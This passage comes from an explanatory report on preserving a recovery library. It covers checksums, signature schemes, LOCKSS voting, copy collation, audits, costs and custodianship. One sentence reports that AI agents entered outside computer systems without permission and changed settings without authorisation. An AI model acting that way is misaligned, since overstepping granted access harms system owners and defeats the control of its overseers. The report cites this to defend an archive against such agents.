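If each of the core's 12,000 pages has five such statements, and tracing each statement takes ten minutes, one expert would need 10,000 hours, or about five years. The full thousand books would take 125 years. Software could find the passages faster, though a person should still read them. Editors will probably have to check all of the core and part of the rest, and mark every page as checked or unchecked.

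### Checksums, signatures and dates

In 2026 several leading AI developers disclosed that their agents had entered outside computer systems without permission, and some agents had changed settings without authorisation. Agents could do the same to a networked archive, so the reference copy that keepers use to check all the others has to stay offline.

Keepers can compare copies quickly with checksums, which are numbers calculated from the text. Adding up each letter's number in the alphabet gives the same total for "ten drops" and "net drops". Multiplying each letter's number by its place in the text before adding gives 532 for "ten drops" and 544 for "net drops". A forger could still add a few harmless words to bring a false text to 532. Archives therefore use stronger formulas such as SHA-256, which turns a text of any length into a number usually printed as 64 characters. Changing one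 letter alters about half of the number's binary digits, and nobody knows a practical way to find another text with the same result.

A thousand books would need 300,000 page checksums, but a tree of checksums combines them into one number, called the root. Suppose four pages have the checksums 532, 218, 405 and 367. A toy rule for joining two numbers is to double the right one, add the left one and keep the last three digits.

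1. Pages 1 and 2 give 532 + 436 = 968. Pages 3 and 4 give 405 + 734 = 1,139, which becomes 139.
2. Joining 968 and 139 gives 1,246, so the root is 246.
3. Someone changes "ten drops" on page 1 to "two drops". The page's checksum becomes 571, the number above it becomes 7, and the root becomes 285.
4. A keeper with the original tree sees that the root is wrong, then that the fault is in pages 1 and 2, and then that it is on page 1.

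Each step halves the number of pages left to check, so a keeper could find one altered page among 300,000 in 19 steps. The root hash is also short enough to engrave on a box or read out over a radio.

But readers must know they have the right root. A digital signature ties the root to a secret that only the keeper has. In the RSA method, the keeper might publish the numbers 33 and 3 and keep 7 secret.

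1. The keeper divides the root, 246, by 33, which leaves 15.
2. The keeper calculates 15<sup>7</sup>, divides it by 33 and gets a remainder of 27, which is the signature.
3. A reader calculates 27<sup>3</sup>, or 19,683, and divides it by 33. The remainder is 15, which matches the root.
4. The altered root, 285, leaves 21, so the signature does not fit.

Anyone who notices that 33 is 3 × 11 can work out the secret number, 7, so real keys use numbers more than 600 digits long.

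A keeper can get a trusted timestamp by sending the root to an independent service, which attaches the time, signs both and returns them. The timestamp shows that the text existed by then, though not that it is true. Publishing a checksum in print can also establish a date. In 1995 the American company Surety began publishing a checksum of its customers' records in *The New York Times*. A forger would have to alter every library's copy of the newspaper to change it.

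### Why signatures age

Anyone who works out a secret key can sign a forgery that is indistinguishable from the original. A large enough quantum computer, which uses quantum physics to speed up certain calculations, could work out RSA secret keys. NIST, the US standards agency, therefore published replacements in 2024. Its main signature standard, ML-DSA, relies on lattices, which are regular grids of points in hundreds of dimensions. Finding the shortest step between two points is very hard for anyone who has only an awkward description of the grid.

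On 30 November 2026 Anthropic published four papers on lattice cryptography results that one of its AI models had found. Three support the security of some kinds of lattice systems. The fourth describes a quantum algorithm that solves certain lattice problems in quasi-polynomial time, meaning that the work grows far more slowly with problem size than it would with an exponential method. A panel of cryptographers, the Cryptography Incident Review Group, found that the attack does not break ML-DSA but expects the attack to improve. On 3 December NIST said it had assessed the results and remained confident in its standards.

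Both judgements may be right and still offer little reassurance about a store's signatures, which someone might need to rely on in 2126. A bank needs a signature to hold only for the length of a transaction.

NIST has also approved SLH-DSA, a signature method that relies only on checksums, not lattices. In the simplest such scheme, a keeper who wants to sign a single yes or no picks two secret numbers and publishes the checksum of each. The keeper then reveals the first secret for yes or the second for no. Anyone can check the revealed number against its published checksum, but a forger would have to work backwards from the other checksum to find the other secret. The keeper signs a whole root by doing this for each of its 256 binary digits. Each set of secrets is safe to use only once, so the standard uses trees of checksums to join a vast number of sets under one public key. Each signature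 takes at least 7,856 bytes, or about eight printed pages, but a store needs only one.

Checksums also become less secure over time. In 2017 researchers made two different files with the same checksum under SHA-1, an older formula. They could choose both files, however, and making a false text that matches the checksum of an existing one is much harder. A store could print checksums from two unrelated formulas in case one fails.

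Caretakers can keep a signature convincing by renewing it. While the old method is still secure, they calculate new checksums and get a new timestamp that covers the text, the old signature and the old date. Nobody can renew the signature on a sealed store, so its makers should use a hash-based signature and print the root in as many unrelated places as they can.

### How libraries vote on their copies

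LOCKSS, the network of libraries that keep copies of the same works, checks texts without any secret that has to stay safe for decades. In the *Paul Evan Peters Award Lecture* (DSHR's Blog, 2025), its founders, Vicky Reich and David Rosenthal, explain that the libraries' machines compare their versions and vote, and that a library that loses can repair its copy from another. Rosenthal's early prototypes proved insecure, so he and a group of Stanford doctoral students published a stronger design in 2003. It works roughly as follows:

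1. Every few months a library's machine picks a random sample of other libraries and asks them to vote on one work.
2. Each voter calculates a checksum from its copy and a fresh random number that the caller has sent. The random number stops a voter from reusing an old answer after its copy has changed.
3. If nearly all the voters agree with the caller, it does nothing. If nearly all disagree, it fetches a new copy and checks again.
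4. If the vote is split, the machine raises an alarm and people investigate.

The 2003 design aimed to resist a patient attacker who had taken over some of the machines and wanted to replace a text everywhere without raising an alarm. For example, an attacker might control 30 per cent of a large network in which each poll samples ten libraries and seven votes for one version count as a landslide. If the attacker's machines always voted for the false text, they would win about 1 per cent of polls and split 34 per cent, which would raise an alarm. An alarm would therefore be about 30 times as likely as a successful change. A more careful attacker would vote honestly unless sure of winning, but any library it fooled would later poll a new sample and probably get the true text back.

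The design also limits the speed of an attack. Libraries call polls at their own slow pace, and taking part requires heavy computation, so an attacker gains little time by buying more machines. In the team's simulations, even very powerful attackers working for years had only a small chance of doing irreparable damage before someone noticed.

While running the system, its founders discovered weaknesses outside the voting. They had hoped that several groups would write their own versions of the software, but libraries lacked the staff, so almost everyone ran Stanford's. A single corrupted update could have affected every voter. Publishers also added advertisements, download counts and watermarks to their pages, so genuine copies no longer matched, and the team had to keep filtering out the differences. A recovery store avoids these mismatches because its text is the same for everyone, but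 it would still need voting programs written independently of one another.

The network also became less open than planned. The largest publishers never let it keep their journals and eventually funded CLOCKSS, a closed network that keeps identical copies in eleven libraries worldwide. When the chemistry journal *Heterocycles* closed in 2023 and vanished from its publisher's website, two of the libraries put all 106 volumes online.

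Reich now considers insiders the biggest threat to digital preservation and cites US government databases that officials have recently removed or altered. She proposes giving copies to many separate owners and making it "easy to find some of the copies, but hard to find all".

### Comparing copies without computers

SHA-256 is impractical without a computer. The programmer Ken Shirriff worked through one of its 64 rounds by hand in almost 17 minutes, and at that speed a page of 2,000 letters would take more than 500 hours. The weighted sum that distinguished "ten drops" from "net drops" is practical for a line of a dose table, and printers could put the total at the end of each line. The Masoretes, Jewish scribes of the early Middle Ages, protected the text of the Hebrew Bible in a similar way by recording how many verses, words and letters it contained. Simple totals catch accidental errors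 but not deliberate changes, so someone other than the book's keeper should hold a second list of them.

Keepers who distrust one another are the best guards, because each has a reason to expose the others. Medieval parties to a contract wrote it twice on one sheet and cut the sheet apart through a word in the middle, so that a forged half would not fit. A store could use the same principle:

1. Print five copies from one checked master and seal each while all five keepers watch.
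2. Give them to rivals, such as competing churches, opposed political parties or neighbouring countries. Each keeper also takes a printed list of the page totals.
3. When a check is due, the keepers meet and inspect the seals. One reads aloud while the others follow in their own copies and call out every difference, including spelling.
4. They write down all the differences before anyone argues about which version is right.

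Textual scholars, who reconstruct old works from copies that disagree, call this word-by-word comparison collation. Reading the core's four million words aloud at 150 words a minute would take about 440 hours, so the keepers should begin with doses, quantities and warnings. They could read out a table of 500 doses in an hour or two. If two microfilms show the same printed pages at the same size, people could lay one over the other against a window and look for letters that do not line up.

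Suppose the master gives a dose of 5 millilitres. The table shows what the keepers might find after someone alters one copy, and after other keepers replace lost copies by reprinting the altered one.

| Copy | Dose, if only C has been altered | Dose, if D and E are reprints of C | Spelling on another page, if D and E are reprints of C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 5 ml | 5 ml | boiled |
| B | 5 ml | 5 ml | boiled |
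| C | 50 ml | 50 ml | bioled |
| D | 5 ml | 50 ml | bioled |
| E | 5 ml | 50 ml | bioled |

If only C has been altered, the other four copies agree on the correct dose. If D and E are reprints of C, a simple vote would select the dangerous dose by three to two. The misspelling shared by C, D and E reveals the mistake, because printers are unlikely to make the same odd error unless they copied it from one another or from a common source. Scholars would therefore count the three as one witness and check which copies still had their original seals. A careful forger would leave no misspelling, so keepers should also record which copy each reprint came from.

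If the error was in the master, all five copies agree and the comparison finds nothing. AI makes such hidden common sources more likely, because five handbooks whose writers all asked the same chatbot for a dose are also only one source for it. Even the audit by Zhao and colleagues could miss this kind of error, because it accepted a title if Google Scholar showed that several papers had cited it. An invented title that enough papers copied would have passed. The keepers should therefore also have a pre-2022 drug handbook that other people compiled, and check the doses of older medicines against it.

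## Paying for the store, checking it and handing it on

Keepers who read their copies aloud to one another have to keep meeting for decades, and somebody has to pay for the meetings and find new keepers. Archivists have the same problem and have set out what a reliable archive should be able to prove.

### What auditors look for

Many archives claimed to comply with the Open Archival Information System before there was an agreed test of compliance. ISO 16363 provides one. Its second edition, ISO's *Audit and certification of trustworthy digital repositories* (2025), reprints *Audit and Certification of Trustworthy Digital Repositories* (2024) by CCSDS, a committee of space agencies. Auditors examine how the archive runs itself, handles its files, and manages equipment and security, and they ask for evidence such as signed agreements and checksum logs. They judge what needs improving instead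 of simply passing or failing the archive, and they return at intervals.

The most useful requirements for a recovery store are those that prepare for its closure. The store must have money in reserve, the legal right to pass on its contents and a written succession plan, ideally with a signed agreement from the successor. Managers should also compare how long a handover would take with how long their funding will last. If moving the collection takes eighteen months and the grant ends in twelve, the move should have started six months ago.

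*Levels of Digital Preservation* (2026) is a shorter test from the National Digital Stewardship Alliance (NDSA), an American group of institutions that preserve digital material. It has four levels in each of five areas. For storage, level 1 is two complete copies in separate places, and level 4 is at least three copies in regions that face different disasters. For integrity, level 1 includes recording checksums, and level 3 adds checking them at fixed intervals. The levels date from 2019, and NDSA added a guide to environmental sustainability in March 2026. A school with one shelf could reach level 1 in a week, but the full ISO audit would be too much for it.

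Neither test assumes that society might collapse. The table applies the main requirements to a recovery store, which is an extrapolation.

| Requirement | Attended store | Sealed store |
|---|---|---|
| Succession plan | Carries over | Settle who owns the box before closing it |
| Copies that face different disasters | Carries over | Carries over |
| No single person able to alter or delete the contents | Carries over | Several keepers watch the sealing |
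| Proof that people can use randomly chosen items | Recovery drills | Drills before sealing |
| Disaster plan, with a copy elsewhere | Carries over, but without outside help | Printed directions to other copies |
| Audited accounts, staff training, suppliers who warn of obsolete equipment | Only while banks, colleges and suppliers exist | Impossible |

CCSDS expects a disaster plan to cover a building that staff cannot enter and illness among essential staff. But it suggests calling national disaster agencies, which may no longer exist. An attended store therefore needs a second plan, one page long, for caretakers with no pay, power or suppliers. It could cover keeping the books dry and away from fire, checking them every year, and copying whatever is fading.

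### How often to check, and how much

eCFR's *What additional requirements apply to the selection and maintenance of electronic records* requires American government agencies to read a sample of their magnetic tapes of permanent records every year. The sample is 50 tapes or 20 per cent, whichever is larger, for a collection of up to 1,800 tapes, and 384 tapes for a bigger one. Agencies must replace any tape with ten or more errors, and copy every tape to a new one before the old one is ten years old. eCFR's *Microforms Records Management* (2009) requires them to inspect film of these records when it is two years old and, if it dates from after 1990, every five years from then on.

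The film rule relies on AIIM's *Recommended Practice for Inspection of Stored Silver-Gelatin Microforms for Evidence of Deterioration* (1990). Inspectors decide which rolls to examine before they start, so that they don't unconsciously pick the odd-looking ones. They smell each roll, unwind it over a light box, and stop about every three metres to look through a lens. Then they grade it from 1 (no visible damage) to 5 (lost information). At grade 4, a reader can identify some letters only from the words around them. A recovery store should treat grade 4 as a failure wherever there are numbers, because a reader can't work out a number, such as a dose, from its context.

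A random sample can show that a large collection is mostly sound. If 1 per cent of the pages were damaged, the chance that 300 random pages would all be sound would be 0.99^300, or 4.9 per cent. If keepers check 300 random pages and find no damage, they can say with 95 per cent confidence that fewer than 1 per cent of all the pages are damaged. In general, when a sample of n items has no damage, the upper limit on the damage rate at that confidence level is about 3 ÷ n, or 3 per cent for 100 items. One damaged page among the 300 raises the limit to about 1.6 per cent.

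The sample must include pages from every shelf and box, because damp tends to ruin neighbouring pages together. Even if the sample shows no damage, 1 per cent of the full store's 300,000 pages could be damaged, and a dose table could be among those 3,000 pages. Keepers should read all the dose tables and warnings every year and sample only the rest.

Sampling works badly for sealed boxes, because there are so few of them. If keepers opened five of 36 boxes and found all five sound, they could be 95 per cent confident only that no more than 15 of the 36 were damaged. Opening a box can also harm its contents, so it would be better to inspect every box from the outside by checking its seals, weighing it to detect water, and reading a humidity card through a small window. Keepers could also store a packet of the same paper and film beside each box, in the same kind of container, for inspectors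 to open instead.

The routine below combines these rules with the earlier finding that three disk checks a year greatly reduce the risk of loss. Nobody has tried the whole routine.

| When | Attended copies | Sealed copies |
|---|---|---|
| Every four months | Compare the disk's checksums with a printed list | Nothing |
| Every year | Look for damp, mould and insects; read 300 random pages and every dose table and warning | Nothing |
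| Every five years | Inspect a sample of the film (also when it is two years old); copy the disk to a new one | Check seals, weight and humidity card; open the test packet |
| Every twenty years | Keepers meet and compare their copies | Open one box, inspect it and reseal it |
| After a flood, fire, break-in or nearby building work | Repeat the yearly check | Visit the box |

Keepers should log every failure with its date, grade, likely cause and repair, and send the log to the other sites so that nobody can hide an embarrassing loss. When one tape fails, American agencies must also read the others that the same cause might have affected. Keepers could gradually use the log to estimate how fast copies are lost, instead of guessing. If a store had 14 copies that faced separate dangers and lost none in 20 years, its loss rate would probably be below about 1.1 per cent a year.

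### What a small store would cost

The estimate below covers four attended sites and ten sealed boxes. Only the disk price is published: *Hard Drive pricing has gotten bad* (Kretzschmar 2026), a blog post by someone who runs servers at home, gives $549.99 for a 20-terabyte drive in an American shop. The other unit costs are round guesses, and a planner should replace them with local quotes.

| Item | Working | Cost |
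|---|---|---|
| Printed starter and core, two sets at each attended site and one in each box | 738 books at $20 | $14,760 |
| Thousand books on microfilm, one set for each copy | 1,680 rolls at $50 | $84,000 |
| Disks for the attended sites | 4 at $550 | $2,200 |
| Boxes, metal pages and lenses | 10 at $2,000 | $20,000 |
| **To set up** | | **about $121,000** |
| Checks at attended sites | 20 days at $300 | $6,000 |
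| Visits to sealed boxes | 2 at $1,000 | $2,000 |
| Rooms and insurance | 4 at $500 | $2,000 |
| New disks every five years | $2,200 ÷ 5 | $440 |
| Coordinator, one day a week | 50 days at $300 | $15,000 |
| **Each year** | | **about $25,400** |

The table leaves out the cost of writing and checking the text. At $50 an hour, the 10,000 hours of expert checking estimated earlier for the core would alone cost $500,000, four times as much as all the objects. Any number of stores can use the same checked text, so groups that want a store should share the editing and print their own copies.

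Storing the text digitally costs almost nothing by comparison. APTrust, a preservation service that American institutions share, will charge members $460 a terabyte each year for its High Assurance storage from April 2027, and $80 for its Deep Archive. At the higher rate, storing the thousand books with their drawings, which take up 5.6 gigabytes, would cost about $2.60 a year on top of membership. Storing a 20-terabyte research dataset for seven years at that rate would cost $64,400, more than a hundred times the price of one disk that would hold it. Most of that money pays for extra copies, checks and staff.

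Disk prices matter far more to big archives. The drive in Kretzschmar's post cost $249.99 in November 2024. Kretzschmar paid $18 a terabyte in 2018 and $12.50 in 2024, and the price is now $27.50. *The rise in drive prices is being driven by AI* (Shanklin, 2026) attributes the increase to demand from AI datacentres, and *Hard Drive Prices Have More Than Doubled* (Loynds, 2026) also cites disrupted helium supplies.

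According to Tom's Hardware's *Internet archival sites struggling to preserve the internet*, the Internet Archive adds about 100 terabytes a day. At those shop prices, one copy of a year's additions would have cost about $456,000 in 2024 and would cost $1 million now. The Archive's founder told 404 Media that the shortage was "a very real issue costing us time and money". Rosenthal's case for regular copying assumes that each new disk stores more per dollar than the last, which has not been true for the past two years. But a further doubling of disk prices would add only $440 a year to the cost of the small store.

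A store that rents online space should also budget for fees. DSHR's Blog reports a survey by the storage company Wasabi in which about half the organisations overspent their cloud storage budgets, because fees roughly doubled the advertised price. Wasabi competes with the large cloud companies, so it has an interest in this finding.

### A yearly budget or an endowment

A yearly budget is easy to start but needs approval every year. If the chance of a cut were 2 per cent each year, which is a guess, the store would have a 36 per cent chance of going 50 years without a gap in funding.

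Recent events in the United States show how such gaps happen. APTrust reports that in 2025 the government ended grants partway through and tried to cap what universities could charge for overheads. Courts later reversed or blocked some of this. APTrust argues that preservation is seldom the first thing managers cut or the first thing they defend. Researchers also tend to assume that the library will keep their data for free, so nobody budgets for it. APTrust sells storage and benefits from this argument, but the warning applies well to a recovery store. A library that accepts a free set of books must still pay to check them, and should list that cost separately in its accounts.

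An endowment is a fund whose investment income pays the bills. If the yearly cost is C, the return after inflation is r, and costs rise g faster than inflation, the fund must hold

C ÷ (r − g).

With a 4 per cent return and steady costs, the small store would need an endowment of $636,000. If wages raised its costs 1 percentage point a year faster than inflation, it would need $848,000. German hyperinflation in 1923 wiped out the capital of many charitable foundations, and a collapse would probably do the same to the store's.

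The best arrangement is a small endowment for the checks and a yearly budget for everything else. Inspections, visits and new disks come to $8,440 a year, which a fund of $211,000 could support at 4 per cent. In a year when the budget fell short, the store would then lose its coordinator but keep its inspections. If all funding stopped, the paper and film could still last for decades.

### Who might look after it

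CERN's *CDS Preservation Policy* commits the European particle-physics laboratory to preserving its documents "for the lifetime of the laboratory". No custodian can keep such a promise beyond its own lifetime, though few say so in writing, so it matters how long the custodian is likely to last. The examples below are mostly famous survivors, so they show what is possible rather than what is usual.

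Many universities have survived for centuries. Clark Kerr, a former president of the University of California, counted about 85 Western institutions founded by 1520 that still existed in recognisable form, and about 70 of them were universities. But a university can survive and still lose its books. Royal commissioners stripped Oxford's library in 1550, the university sold the empty shelves and desks a few years later, and the library reopened only in 1602.

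Some religious bodies have kept books for even longer. Saint Catherine's Monastery in Egypt dates from the sixth century and still has its library. But between 1536 and 1540 Henry VIII closed roughly 800 religious houses in England and Wales, and most of their books were lost or scattered. Ten copies of a book, each in a different monastery of the same church, could all have been lost this way.

Most public libraries date from after 1850, and they depend on yearly budgets. Families rarely last as custodians. When the business scholar John Ward traced 200 Illinois manufacturers from 1924 to 1984, only 13 per cent still belonged to the same family. But families can act when officials can't. In Timbuktu, Mali, families had kept manuscripts at home for generations, and in 2012 they helped librarians smuggle most of the city's collections away from armed Islamists.

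A store should therefore use several kinds of custodian in each region, and each custodian should name a successor of a different kind. A church could name a university, and a family could name the town library.

### Oslo's hundred-year handover

*A Library to Die For* (Hill, 2026) describes Future Library, an artwork by the Scottish artist Katie Paterson that is a small working example of a handover planned over a century. Each year a writer delivers a manuscript, which is kept in a locked drawer in Oslo's main library. Nobody may read the manuscripts until 2114, when trees grown from a thousand saplings planted in a forest outside the city in 2014 will supply the paper to print them all.

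The city of Oslo has signed a contract to look after the forest and the room until 2114, while a trust chooses the writers. At a public ceremony in the forest each year, the writer gives the manuscript to Paterson, who passes it to a city official. Paterson and the producer, Anne Beate Hovind, bring their children and grandchildren. A recovery store could copy the ceremony by having the outgoing and incoming keepers do one yearly check together in front of local people.

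The project is only twelve years into its planned hundred, and its founders still run it. Paterson says it would not exist without Hovind, who spent 15 years dealing with permits and funding cycles and once scrubbed graffiti off the wall. The trust exists so that the work does not depend on personal relationships, but its hardest test will come when Hovind leaves. The project's secrecy would also be a mistake for a recovery store, because damage to the pages would go unnoticed if nobody were allowed to read them.

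### Rules for finding and opening a sealed copy

After a collapse no court would enforce a store's rules, so they should be few and easy to follow. These are a proposal.

1. Mark the site with carved stone or fired clay, because people steal metal for scrap. The marker lists the contents and says that there is no food, fuel or money inside.
2. At each visit, keepers add the date to the marker. While the latest date is less than six years old, two keepers from different organisations must open the box together.
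3. If the latest date is older than that, or nobody knows what year it is, anyone may open the box. The keepers have probably gone.
4. Whoever opens it lets people read the pages on water and illness at once. The other books stay at the site until someone has copied the starter book.
5. Anyone may read and copy the contents, free of charge. Nobody may own them.

The fourth rule follows American practice for microfilm, under which agencies consult only duplicates of the master film. Copying a short book by hand is feasible. At 20 words a minute, the starter's 100,000 words would take about 83 hours, so ten people could finish in little more than a day. The core's four million words would take them six weeks, and they could begin with the subjects they needed most.

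An armed group could still seize a box and sell access to it, or use it to gain power over neighbours. The public copies in nearby libraries, schools and town halls are the best defence, because they make a seizure worthless. Public ownership should help too. Hovind first thought that buying private land would be simpler, but then persuaded Oslo's elected officials to put the forest and the manuscript room under the city's protection. Reading the first pages aloud in public on the day a box is opened would also help, because a group cannot charge people for advice they have already heard.
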